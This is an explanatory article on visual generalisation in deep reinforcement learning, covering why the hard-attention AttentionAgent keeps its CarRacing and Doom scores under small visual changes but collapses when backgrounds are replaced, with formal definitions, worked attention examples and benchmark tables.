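# Why attention-based policies fail when environments change drastically, and what generalisation benchmarks in deep reinforcement learning test

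## What does it mean for an agent that sees to generalise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment. At each time step the agent receives some information about the environment, takes an action, and gets a number, the reward, that scores what happened. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the adjustable part is a neural network. In visual deep reinforcement learning, the network's input is a picture, such as the screen of a driving game or a frame from a camera on a robot arm.

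An agent generalises when it keeps performing well in conditions that differ from its training conditions. A network that learns a driving game from the screen can come to depend on the road, the car and the steering rules, but also on the particular shade of green used for the grass. Attention, a computation that gives some parts of an input more weight than others, might help an agent generalise. The best-known agent of this kind, AttentionAgent (2020), kept its driving score when small irrelevant details changed, but its score collapsed when the whole background was replaced, although the driving task was the same. Explaining this failure requires a formal description of what changed and what did not.

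### States, images and the renderer

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a distribution over starting states, a transition rule P(s′|s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function r(s, a). "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the driving game, the state holds the car's position, speed and heading, and the shape of the track.

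An agent that works from pixels receives an observation o, here an image, while the state s stays hidden. A partially observable Markov decision process therefore adds a rule, O(o|s), which gives the probability that the environment shows image o when the hidden state is s. For images, this rule is the renderer. Many games render deterministically, so each state has exactly one image, but sensor noise or a randomly chosen backdrop spreads the probability over several. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) is a test suite built around this separation between state and image. It uses a simple platform game in which experimenters can alter the renderer without changing the transition rule or the rewards.

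The agent's behaviour is its policy, the function π(a|o) that maps what it observes to a probability for each action. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects in an episode, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected return:

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

In one time step, the renderer produces an image o from the environment's state s, the policy produces an action a from o, and the environment produces a reward and the next state from s and a. The last stage doesn't use the image, so the image can influence the future only through the action it leads to.

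### What can change between training and testing

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions an agent trained in and those it meets in a test. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort such shifts by writing the probability of everything that happens in one step as a product:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o|s) · p(a|s, o) · p(s′|s, a) · p(r|s, a, s′)

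Any of the factors can shift. The middle one is the policy, which can change without any learning, for example when engineers run the same network at lower numerical precision. The other four belong to the environment, and a change of task usually alters more than one of them.

| What changes | Example in a driving game |
|---|---|
| Renderer | The grass has another colour, or the camera sits at another angle |
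| Starting states | The episode begins on a track with a different layout |
| Dynamics | The road is icy, so the same steering moves the car differently |
| Reward | Points go to saving fuel instead of covering distance |
| Task | The car must park instead of completing a lap |

Objects can move on the screen without the environment shifting. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, the agent trains with obstacles that advance one cell per step under a fixed rule, so that movement is part of the training environment. The dynamics would shift if the obstacles started to move at random.

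Researchers disagree about where a new background belongs in this table. Cherepanov and colleagues put it in the renderer. Wibowo and colleagues count a static background as part of the starting state, a moving one as part of the dynamics, and only the camera's own settings as part of the observation rule. The disagreement is over what counts as "state". Repainting the grass changes the state if "state" includes the grass's colour, but if it includes only what affects transitions and rewards, repainting changes how the environment draws an unchanged state. The narrower meaning suits the puzzle of the driving agent better because it separates what matters for driving from what does not. Under that meaning, a visual shift changes only how states look, while dynamics, rewards and task stay the same.

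The phrase "wholesale change" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a visual shift that replaces most of the scene, or new geometry, new rules or a new task. An agent that copes with one kind of change could still fail under the other.

Some tests are also unfair because no policy could pass them. In *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Irpan and Song (2019) propose that a generalisation benchmark should admit a single policy that is optimal in every training and test environment. Their counterexample is a simulated robot that observes only the positions and velocities of its joints while the experimenter varies gravity. The best action depends on the strength of gravity, which the robot cannot determine from a single observation. A policy without memory therefore has to compromise, and a low score reflects the missing information more than the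 quality of the learning.

A purely visual shift can be unfair in this way, as an example from the taxonomy of Wibowo and colleagues shows. In training, the agent starts on the left in 70% of episodes, and the camera shows its position accurately. In the test, it starts on the left in only 30% of episodes, but the camera now mirrors the scene. The agent therefore sees "left" at the start of 70% of episodes in both cases, so the first image does not reveal the change, although in the test the agent is on the right whenever it sees "left". It can find out only by moving and seeing itself move the wrong way. Mirroring alone, which changes only the renderer, is enough to make the same image call for opposite actions in training and in the test.

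If the grass changes colour but the road remains visible, the road's shape still shows which way to steer, so some policy can drive well with both the old colours and the new. If the trained policy fails with the new colours, the fault therefore lies in that policy.

### Testing a policy without retraining it

In zero-shot evaluation, experimenters test a trained policy in changed conditions without further training. The common formalism comes from *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which adapted the older contextual Markov decision process. In this kind of decision process, the environment draws a context c at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. The context may be a random seed, a level number, or a list of settings such as the friction of the road and the colour of the grass. The renderer, starting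 states, dynamics and reward may all depend on the context, but the set of actions must stay the same. Each value of c gives one ordinary environment, so the full range of values gives a family of them.

The experimenter picks one set of contexts for training and another for testing. In Procgen, OpenAI's suite of arcade games with automatically generated levels, the context is the level's seed. The standard protocol trains a policy on 200 fixed levels for 25 million steps, then tests it on the full range of levels. "No further training" means no gradient updates during the test, as *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) states explicitly. Under Kirk and colleagues' definition, the policy may still use everything it has seen so far in the episode, so a network that detects an icy road within a few seconds and steers accordingly still counts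 as zero-shot.

The standard measure of what a policy loses is the generalisation gap:

gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_test(π)

Here each J is the expected return averaged over the contexts of its set. A policy that scores 900 in the training contexts and 300 in the test contexts has a gap of 600. A gap of zero does not prove skill, because an agent that acts at random scores equally badly in both sets. The gap can also be small because the test set is easier than the training set. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend test performance as the main measure and the gap as a supplement.

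The meaning of a generalisation gap depends on how the training and test sets are related. In Procgen, the same generator produces both, so a policy that does well on its 200 training levels and badly on the rest has fitted the peculiarities of those 200. Irpan and Song call this out-of-sample error, a term from statistics, and distinguish it from out-of-distribution error, which appears when the test contexts come from a different source. Training on more levels from the same generator tends to reduce out-of-sample error, but is not guaranteed to reduce out-of-distribution error.

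Kirk and colleagues classify tests more precisely when a context's settings have a numerical order. If training covers road friction from 0.1 to 0.5 but skips 0.3, a test at 0.3 is interpolation and a test at 0.9 is extrapolation. Combinatorial interpolation falls between the two. Each setting is familiar but the combination is new, such as green ground at night after training on green ground by day and brown ground by night. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) applies the split between familiar and held-out contexts to car racing, with a single policy that drives 100 vehicles absent from its training. Backgrounds fit this scheme badly because no photograph lies between two others in any obvious way. If training used a single backdrop, every other backdrop is outside the training distribution, even if it looks only slightly different to a person.

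Even test contexts from the same source as the training contexts can contain states that the agent could not have encountered in training. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, call a state reachable if some sequence of actions in the training environments could have led to it. They trained agents in a small grid of four rooms from 40 starting states and tested them from 40 new ones. In one test set, only the agent's position and direction were new, so every state was reachable. In the other, the doorways were also in new places, so none of the states were reachable. Agents that explored more during training did better on both sets. On the reachable set, they did better because exploring more gave them practice in states that could appear in the test. The researchers attribute the improvement on the unreachable set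 to better internal representations.

A later grid world shows how a policy can come to rely on a visual cue. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a cross-shaped grid with the goal at its centre and four training contexts. In each context the agent starts at the end of a different arm, on a background of a different colour. Along the best routes the colour perfectly predicts the correct move, so a policy can earn full reward by learning "on this colour, go down" and ignoring where it is. A cue that predicts reward in training, although the task does not depend on it, is called a shortcut. This shortcut is useless in testing, where the background is white. If training covers all reachable states, the agent sees every colour in every arm, and colour no longer predicts the correct move.

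### A visual shift swaps one policy for another

In the cross-shaped grid, the white background does not change the walls, the moves or the goal, so only the agent's behaviour can differ. Cherepanov and colleagues formalise this observation as a theorem.

Fix a policy π(a|o) and a renderer O. For each hidden state s, take every image the renderer might show, look up what the policy would do with it, and average, weighting each image by its probability:

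π_O(a|s) = Σ π(a|o) · O(o|s), summed over all images o

(For a continuous range of images, the sum becomes an integral.) The result is the induced state policy, which gives the probability of each action in each hidden state, as if the agent could see the state directly. The idea is older than the benchmark. Müller and Montúfar (2021) call the same object the effective policy in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*.

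The theorem says that running the pixel policy π behind the renderer O produces exactly the same distribution over sequences of states and actions as running π_O in the underlying world with the states in plain view. The proof is short:

1. Given the state s, the renderer draws an image and the policy draws an action from that image alone. The probability of action a in state s is therefore the average above, which is π_O(a|s).
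2. The next state depends only on s and a, by the same rule P in both cases.
3. The starting states also have the same distribution in both cases, so the two processes agree at the first step and, by repeating steps 1 and 2, at every later one.

Return is a function of states and actions, so the expected returns are equal too. The same holds for success rate, distance covered, and anything else one can compute from the states and actions. For two renderers it follows that

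J(π behind O_train) − J(π behind O_test) = J(π_train) − J(π_test)

where π_train and π_test are the two induced policies, both acting in one unchanged world. A visual shift is thus equivalent to leaving the world alone and replacing the driver.

In a toy example, a road has two hidden states, a left bend and a right bend, and a coin flip picks one at every step. The agent can steer left or right, earning 1 point for steering with the bend and 0 for steering against it. An episode lasts ten steps, and rewards are not discounted. In training, the renderer draws left bends on green ground and right bends on brown ground. One policy has learned to use the ground colour, steering left with probability 0.9 on green and 0.1 on brown. A second policy is just as accurate but follows the shape of the road and ignores the ground.

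| Renderer | Colour rule: chance of steering left at a left bend | Colour rule: chance of steering left at a right bend | Return, colour rule | Return, shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training colours | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 9 |
| All ground green | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 |
| Random colour at each step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 9 |
| Colours swapped | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |

With the colours swapped, the colour rule steers the wrong way nine times out of ten and its gap is 8 points, although neither the network's weights nor the road has changed. The two middle rows have the same return for different reasons. On all-green ground the agent nearly always steers left, while under random colours its steering is no better than chance. The first row matters most for what training can achieve, because both rules earn 9 there, so the training reward gives no reason to prefer the rule that will still work when the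 colours change.

The toy case is easier than a real driving game in that a wrong turn does not affect the next bend. In the game, a bad action takes the car onto the verge, where the dynamics are the same but the hidden states themselves may be ones the agent rarely met in training, so its next action is likely to be worse.

Cherepanov and colleagues state that the theorem only restates the problem. It rules out altered dynamics or rewards as the cause of a gap, but it does not predict which images will cause which policy to fail. Nor does it show that a renderer alone is at fault, since one policy in the table fails and another is unaffected.

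They also prove it only for policies that react only to the current image, whereas many agents carry a memory from step to step. Müller and Montúfar mention the standard remedy of treating the memory as part of the state. The policy then outputs both an action and an updated memory at each step, and the averaging works as before. In practice, a misleading image can now do harm through what it leaves in memory as well as through the action it triggers.

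### Self-attention on three patches

An attention module is one component of the function π(a|o), so it has no direct access to the hidden state and must select what to attend to from pixels. The relevant form here is self-attention, in which every element of an input scores every other element. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues used it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) to build the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

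Take an image cut into patches, small squares that the network treats as units. From each patch the network computes three lists of numbers by multiplying the patch's pixel values with three learned matrices. The query stands for what the patch is looking for, the key for what it offers to others, and the value for the content it passes on. These glosses are only an aid to memory, since training sets the matrices and nothing forces them to have such a meaning. To score patch j from the point of view of patch i, the network takes the dot product of query i and key j: it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It divides each score by √d, where d is the length of the lists, and passes the scores through the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. For all patches at once, with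 the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, this reads

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The division keeps the scores from growing with d, the length of the query and key. If the entries of both are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores make the softmax's gradients tiny, which stalls learning.

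Now let the image have three patches, showing the car, the edge of the road and some grass, with lists of length 4. The car's query is (2, 0, 0, 0). The keys are (1, 0, 0, 1) for the car, (2, 1, 0, 0) for the road edge and (0, 1, 0, 2) for the grass. The dot products are 2, 4 and 0, and division by √4 = 2 gives 1, 2 and 0. The exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 1.00, with a total of 11.11, so the car's weights are 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. With (0, 2, 0, 0) as the road edge's query and (1, 0, 0, 1) as the grass's, the full set of weights is:

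| Scoring patch | Weight on car | Weight on road edge | Weight on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Road edge | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Grass | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Each patch's output is the weighted sum of the values. If the values were the single numbers 10, 20 and 0, the car's output would be about 15.8, most of it from the road edge.

The weights in a row are shares of a fixed total. Suppose someone repaints the grass, and the new pixels change its key so that its scaled score with the car's query rises from 0 to 4. The car's weights become 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. The road edge loses most of its share even though its pixels haven't changed.

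## How does an attention-based policy choose what to look at?

In the three-patch example, attention weights mixed the patches' values into new outputs. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) presented AttentionAgent, which computes its weights in almost the same way but has no values to mix. It uses the weights to rank the patches and keeps only the top ten. This is hard attention, which passes on only the K highest-scoring elements, whereas soft attention, as in the Transformer, passes on a weighted sum of all of them.

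### One time step

At each step the agent shrinks the game's picture to 96 × 96 pixels and scales the colour values to lie between 0 and 1. It then slides a 7 × 7 pixel window over the picture, 4 pixels at a time, which gives 23 × 23 = 529 patches. Neighbouring patches overlap by 3 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so each patch is a list of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers.

Two learned layers turn each of these lists into a key and a query of 4 numbers each. The agent compares every patch with every patch, including itself, which yields 529 × 529 = 279,841 scores. It divides the scores by √147, where 147 is the length of the input (the standard Transformer uses the length of the key), and applies the softmax to each row. The two layers have 592 parameters each, so 1,184 learned numbers generate nearly 280,000 new weights for every frame. Tang and colleagues call this an indirect encoding.

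Since the weights in a row sum to 1, they interpret the row as one vote, which a patch splits among all the patches, itself included. The sum of a column is then the total that one patch receives from all the others and itself. Here is such a vote with four patches and K = 2:

| Voting patch | Corner marker | Road edge | Asphalt | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner marker | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
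| Road edge | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Asphalt | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Grass | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| **Votes received** | **1.70** | **1.10** | **0.75** | **0.45** |

The patches containing the corner marker and the road edge receive the most votes. The agent then finds the centres of these two patches as fractions of the picture's height and width, say (0.40, 0.60) and (0.55, 0.35). It passes on only these four numbers, with the patches ordered by vote rank, and leaves out their colours, shapes and vote totals.

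The real agent selects ten patches, so twenty numbers reach the controller, the part that turns the selected information into an action. The controller is a long short-term memory network (LSTM) with only 16 units. An LSTM carries memory from one step to the next, which the controller needs because a single frame does not show how fast anything is moving. The LSTM and its output layer have 2,483 parameters, bringing the agent's total to 3,667.

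The attention module has no positional encoding, the extra signal a Transformer uses to track each element's position, so two patches with identical pixels receive identical votes wherever they are in the picture. The controller receives only the coordinates of the chosen patches. Tang and colleagues were surprised that coordinates alone sufficed. They attribute this to the two parts being trained together. If the attention module reliably picks road edges, the controller can treat each coordinate as the location of a road edge without having to identify what is there.

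The agent could select ten patches and pass on features other than their coordinates. Tang and colleagues list alternatives, such as a histogram of each patch's colours or the output of a small image-processing network, but they chose coordinates for simplicity.

### Why the selection has no useful gradient

Engineers usually train neural networks by backpropagation, which computes how a slight change in each parameter would affect the final result, then adjusts each parameter to improve that result. For the patch vote, this calculation doesn't show which way to adjust the parameters.

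Suppose training gradually shifts votes from the road edge to the asphalt. After a shift of 0.17, the road edge has 0.93 and the asphalt 0.92. The road edge still ranks higher, so the controller receives the same four numbers as before. A further shift of 0.01 puts the asphalt ahead, and the second pair of coordinates jumps from (0.55, 0.35) to the asphalt patch's location. The output's derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Gradients have no other path from the controller back to the keys and queries, because a patch's coordinates don't depend on its votes. The web edition of *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* attributes this problem to sorting and slicing.

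Tang and colleagues therefore trained the agent with CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. This algorithm needs only a score for each set of parameters it tries. As Hansen (2016) describes it in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, each generation runs as follows:

1. Draw a population of candidates from a normal distribution, x = m + σ · N(0, C). Each x is a complete set of parameters, m is the current best guess, σ the overall step size, and C a covariance matrix that sets how far, and in which combinations, the parameters vary.
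2. Score every candidate and rank them.
3. Move m to a weighted average of the better candidates, often about the top half, with the largest weights on the best.
4. Adjust C and σ, so that the next generation searches more widely in directions that have paid off.

Tang and colleagues used 256 candidates per generation and an initial step size of 0.1. They averaged each candidate's score over 16 episodes of the driving game or 5 of the shooting game, so each generation takes 4,096 episodes in the driving game. If each of those episodes runs its full 1,000 steps, six generations take about 25 million steps, which is as many as Procgen's standard protocol allows for an entire training run.

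This method is practical because the agent is small. C has about 6.7 million distinct entries for the agent's 3,667 parameters, but would have about 99 billion for a conventional network with 445,955 parameters, which Tang and colleagues used as a baseline.

Pinto and Tavares (2025) found in *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* that evolved agents tend to settle into whichever attention strategy establishes itself early. Once the controller has adapted to one strategy, a candidate that attends differently gives it coordinates with a different meaning and scores badly, even if the new strategy would be better in the long run.

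### The two games and the scores

In CarRacing, the agent sees a car from above on a randomly generated closed track through green grass, and controls its steering, acceleration and braking. The track consists of n tiles, and the agent earns 1000/n points for each tile it visits and loses 0.1 points per time step. An episode ends when the car has visited every tile or after 1,000 steps. According to Pinto and Tavares, driving far off the track also ends the episode, with a 100-point penalty.

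By convention, an agent solves the task if it averages more than 900 points over 100 consecutive episodes. This threshold separates complete laps from incomplete ones. An agent that visits every tile collects 1,000 points and loses at most 100 for time, while an agent that misses some tiles either uses up all 1,000 steps or leaves the track, and ends below 900. A score of 914 corresponds to a complete lap in 860 steps.

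DoomTakeCover takes place in a rectangular room in the first-person shooter Doom. Monsters along the far wall throw fireballs, and the agent can step left, step right or stand still. It earns 1 point for every step it survives, up to 2,100, and an average score above 750 counts as solving the task.

Tang and colleagues compared their agent with several others. The world-model agent learns to compress and predict the game's pictures and then acts on the compressed version, and a variant of it evolves all its parameters with a genetic algorithm. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard gradient-based method. The scores are averages over 100 episodes, with standard deviations:

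| Agent | Parameters | CarRacing | DoomTakeCover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 3,667 | 914 ± 15 | 1125 ± 589 |
| World model | 4,733,485 | 906 ± 21 | 1092 ± 556 |
| World model, evolved | 4,733,485 | 903 ± 73 | not given |
| PPO | 445,955 | 865 ± 159 | not given |

On the unmodified games, the attention agent scores about as well as the best of the other agents and has far fewer parameters. Its 33-point lead in DoomTakeCover could easily be due to chance, since the standard deviations are near 600 over 100 episodes. Tang and colleagues attribute this spread to fireballs that approach from outside the agent's field of view. Their headline figure of 1,000 times fewer parameters is correct for the world models, but the factor is about 120 for PPO.

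The selected patches mostly match what a person would pick. In CarRacing, they lie along the borders of the road and shift to a bend before the car turns. The patches with the most votes contain the red and white markers at corners. Patches with almost no votes are featureless. In DoomTakeCover, the selected patches include fireballs and monsters.

Some of the agent's choices are less expected. On the track, most of the patches it selects are on the left side of the road, which makes sense only because the car always drives the loop anticlockwise. In the shooting game, it also selects parts of the status panel at the bottom of the screen, especially the portrait in the middle. Tang and colleagues suspect that it uses these as fixed reference points to judge how far away the fireballs are.

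### What the controller cannot see

People absorbed in a demanding task can miss things in plain sight, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Tang and Ha (2020), in *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose that an attention-based policy could benefit from the same limitation, because details that never reach the controller cannot confuse it.

The agent's actions depend on the picture only through the ordered list of the winning patches' coordinates. If someone repaints part of the scene and the same patches win in the same order at every step, the controller receives the same numbers and takes the same actions. The generalisation gap is then exactly zero, however different the picture looks. In the four-patch vote, the asphalt's total could rise from 0.75 to 0.90, and the road edge's total fall by the same amount, without affecting the car.

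However, the guarantee covers only the controller. The attention module still processes all 529 patches in every frame, and even the discarded patches vote on the ranking. Suppose new paint on the grass changes how the grass patch splits its vote, so that it now gives 0.05 to the corner marker, 0.10 to the road edge, 0.80 to the asphalt and 0.05 to itself. The totals become 1.40, 0.90, 1.35 and 0.35. The asphalt replaces the road edge in the controller's input, although the grass remains in last place and its own content never reaches the controller. Whether the design generalises therefore depends on how stable the ranking is, and the design does nothing to keep it stable.

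### Segments, soft attention and transformers

Pinto and Tavares kept the hard selection but replaced the square patches with segments of the image. Their agent reduces each picture to at most eight colours and treats every connected region of one colour as a unit. It describes each region with 11 numbers, including its colour, centre, area and proportions. A CarRacing frame averages about 13 regions, compared with 529 patches. The attention module then needs only 63 parameters, and the controller is also smaller because it receives the centre of only one region. The agent has 1,406 parameters in total, 62% fewer than AttentionAgent.

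For a fair comparison, the patch-based agent was retrained with half the population, half the episodes per candidate and half the generations, which is an eighth of the original budget. In CarRacing, the segment agent scored 910 and the patch agent 889. In DoomTakeCover, their scores of 931 and 959 did not differ significantly, but a larger segment agent, with 2,671 parameters and ten selected regions, scored 1,193.

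The driving agent settled on a single region, which is part of the grass. When the road divides the grass in two, the smaller piece usually lies in the direction the car must turn. The agent steers by the centre of that piece, even though a person would call the grass background. Hard attention encourages an agent to find a compact cue, but not necessarily the one its designer had in mind.

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, instead built a soft attention agent for Atari games. An image-processing network turns the screen into a grid of 27 × 20 locations, each with a key and a value. The controller computes four queries from its memory of the previous step. Each query produces a set of weights over the 540 locations, and the controller receives the four weighted sums of the values. Psychologists would call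 this top-down attention, since what the agent is doing influences where it looks. AttentionAgent works bottom-up, because it computes both keys and queries from the current picture. Every operation in the Atari agent has a derivative, so ordinary backpropagation trains the whole agent.

The attention agent's median score over 57 games was 407% of a human's, compared with 285% for a similar network without attention. Replacing its top-down queries with bottom-up attention lowered the median on seven games from 541% to about 275%, although bottom-up attention did better on one game, Seaquest.

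Mott and colleagues also pasted an extra fish into the Seaquest picture, without adding one to the game itself. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired, then turned back and fired again when it did not disappear. They present this as evidence that the agent responds to new situations and has not memorised a routine. The test also shows that an agent can be misled by an object it attends to.

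Large transformer policies, including the vision-language-action models that control robots, apply soft attention to all of their input. A typical one converts each camera image into 256 tokens, which correspond to patches, and processes them all, as Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *See What Matters*. Some researchers now place a hard selection step in front of such a policy, mainly to save computation. For instance, *APS-VLA* (2026) describes a selector that keeps a fixed number of tokens per camera while the policy behind it stays frozen.

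These selectors also show that hard attention does not always require evolution. *The Better You Learn, The Smarter You Prune* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes a hard choice when computing the action but uses the slope of a softmax when computing gradients, as if the choice had been soft. Random noise added to the scores during training makes the model try different selections. On simulated manipulation tasks, the model kept 78 of 512 tokens on average and succeeded in 97.4% of trials, compared with 94.8% for the model without selection. Feng and colleagues avoid the discontinuity of a hard choice by having their network output continuous coordinates and blend the four nearest tokens, so the sampling point can move smoothly across the image.

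| Design | What it scores | Source of the queries | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 529 square patches | Current image | Coordinates of 10 patches |
| Segment agent (CarRacing) | About 13 colour regions | Current image | Coordinates of 1 region |
| Atari agent of Mott and colleagues | 540 grid locations | Controller's memory | 4 weighted sums over all locations |
| Typical transformer robot policy | 256 tokens per image | The tokens themselves | Weighted sums over all tokens |

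All four designs compute their scores from pixels with learned parameters and a softmax, so a visual shift can redirect attention in any of them. With hard attention, a change in the scores has no effect until it crosses a threshold, at which point one element abruptly replaces another. The output of soft attention changes gradually with the scores, and no element's weight reaches zero.

In practice the difference can be smaller. When Mott and colleagues set every weight below a tenth of the largest to zero in their trained agent, its scores in four games stayed about the same. The agent had learned to concentrate its attention so strongly that the smaller weights hardly affected its scores, at least on the kind of images it was trained on.

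Hard attention also leaves an exact record of what reached the controller. Soft weights are harder to interpret, and *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026), a study of simulated driving, repeats the established warning that they may not reflect what a model relies on. But even hard attention's record doesn't show how the controller uses its input. In DoomTakeCover, the segment agent with a single region ignored the fireballs. It tracked the rightmost monster and moved rhythmically from side to side, which works because the monsters aim at the agent's current position. Since it survived about as long as the patch-based agent, Pinto and Tavares suspect that the patch-based controller may also rely mostly on rhythm and make little use of the fireballs that its attention module reliably selects.

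## What did the attention-based agent survive, and what broke it?

A hard-attention agent drives as before if a change of scenery leaves the same patches with the most votes, in the same order. Tang and colleagues tested how well their agent copes with such changes by altering CarRacing and DoomTakeCover after training and running the trained agent for 100 episodes in each altered version. They required every modification to preserve the core task and all critical information, so a policy that ignores the modification can still do well.

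### Six small changes

One CarRacing test changes the colours of the road and grass at the start of each episode, then keeps them fixed until the episode ends. The game draws two random numbers between −0.2 and 0.2, and adds one to the road's red, green and blue values and the other to the grass's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each surface mostly gets brighter or darker, because all three of its values change by the same amount. The road starts as grey (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and the grass as green (0.4, 0.8, 0.4), so they always differ by at least 0.2 in at least one value, which keeps the road visible against the grass.

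Tang's code for drawing the modified tracks, *car racing*, doesn't change the colour of the light green squares that cover a quarter of the grass, or of the red and white markers at corners. The colours that do change vary only within a narrow range. By contrast, in the CarRacing experiments of *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), part of the background could take any colour.

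Another test places a black bar on each side of the game window. Each bar covers 75 of the window's 1,000 pixels of width, so together they hide 15% of it. The last CarRacing test adds a red blob that follows the car. Tang and colleagues put the blob north-east of the car. The car drives the loop anticlockwise, so the blob seldom covers the road.

Each modified version of DoomTakeCover had higher walls, a different floor texture, or a blue sign with text near the top of the screen, where it did not block anything the agent needed to see.

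They compared their agent with PPO and the two world-model agents, using released code. The world models scored somewhat lower in these reruns than in the original publications. The tables give average scores with standard deviations over 100 episodes:

| CarRacing | Original | Colours | Side bars | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 914 ± 15 | 866 ± 112 | 900 ± 35 | 898 ± 53 |
| World model | 901 ± 37 | 655 ± 353 | 166 ± 137 | 446 ± 299 |
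| World model, evolved | 859 ± 79 | 442 ± 362 | 675 ± 254 | 833 ± 135 |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | 505 ± 464 | 615 ± 217 | 855 ± 172 |

| DoomTakeCover | Original | Higher walls | New floor | Hovering text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 1125 ± 589 | 934 ± 560 | 1120 ± 613 | 1035 ± 627 |
| World model | 959 ± 564 | 243 ± 104 | 218 ± 69 | 240 ± 63 |

In CarRacing, AttentionAgent's score fell by 48 points with the new colours, 14 with the bars and 16 with the blob. The ordinary world model's score fell by 735 points with the bars. That model compresses each image for its controller, using a network trained to reconstruct images of the game. Tang and colleagues suspect that the compressed version therefore keeps details that help reconstruct the scene but don't matter for driving, and that changes in those details mislead the controller.

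"Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents" concludes that its agent generalises to all the modifications while the baselines fail. The table supports this for the colours and bars but not for the blob, where PPO lost only 10 points and the evolved world model 26, although neither has an attention module. The new colours also hurt AttentionAgent more than its average score suggests. The average fell below the 900 points that count as solving the task, and the standard deviation rose from 15 to 112, so some episodes went much worse than others.

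The DoomTakeCover scores are noisier. A difference between two of the agent's averages has a standard error of 80 to 90 points, so the agent's 90-point loss with the hovering text could easily be chance. Its 191-point loss with higher walls is more than twice the standard error and is probably real. The world model lost about three quarters of its score in every version, far more than chance would explain, but it is the only baseline for these tests.

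Tang and colleagues admit that their modifications suit attention-based methods. They left the properties of the objects of interest unchanged, and write that if those properties changed, their agent might do as badly as methods without sparse attention, or worse. The red and white corner markers, which receive the most votes in CarRacing, keep their colours in every test, and the fireballs and monsters in DoomTakeCover always look the same. An agent that finds fireballs by their colour could pass all three DoomTakeCover tests and still fail if the fireballs turned blue. In CarRacing, only the colour test changes something the agent steers by, the road, and the agent lost the most points in that test.

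### A second road

Tang and colleagues also drew a fake lane beside the real one and set its blue channel to give it a different tint. The agent attended to the fake lane and crossed over to drive in it. They report no score for this test, but they take it as a sign that the agent's robustness comes mostly from attending to the right thing, not from logical reasoning.

The picture contained enough information to choose the correct road. According to Gym's documentation for *Car Racing*, the car starts each episode in the centre of the road, so a policy that stayed on the road it started on would have passed. But each training episode had only one road, so following anything that looked like a road earned full reward. In the test, the agent still followed a road competently, but the wrong one, a pattern researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

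### Replaced backgrounds

In the remaining tests, Tang and colleagues replaced all the grass with a different background. When the background was a cat video, the selected patches moved to a cat with a white belly, and the car stopped. A video of an arcade game also drew the agent's attention away from the road. Tang and colleagues reported no score for either test.

In *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, Tang and Ha (2021) trained AttentionAgent on the ordinary green track, where it averaged 901 points, then tested it with the grass replaced by each of four images, labelled "KOF", "Mt. Fuji", "Ukiyoe" (a style of Japanese woodblock print) and "DS". Its average fell to between −56 and −107. Other agents in the same experiment scored several hundred points on three of the four backgrounds, so the road was still visible enough to drive on in at least those three.

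The harshest background in the 2020 tests was uniform noise, which gives every point of the ground a random colour. Tang's code draws new noise for every frame, so the ground flickers. The agent attended only to the noise and scored −58, with a standard deviation of 12.

The amount of the picture that changes does not explain these results. The colour test altered the whole road and three quarters of the grass, and the agent's score fell by 48 points. It fell by 972 points in the noise test, which left the road unchanged.

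### How much of the track does a score of −58 represent?

The reward rule makes it possible to translate such scores into driving. Written as a formula, it gives an average score R of approximately

R = 1000 f − 0.1 T − 100 p

where f is the average share of tiles visited, T the average number of steps, and p the share of episodes that end with the car far off the track. If every episode runs for the full 1,000 steps, then T = 1,000 and p = 0, and the share of the track is

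f = (R + 100) / 1000

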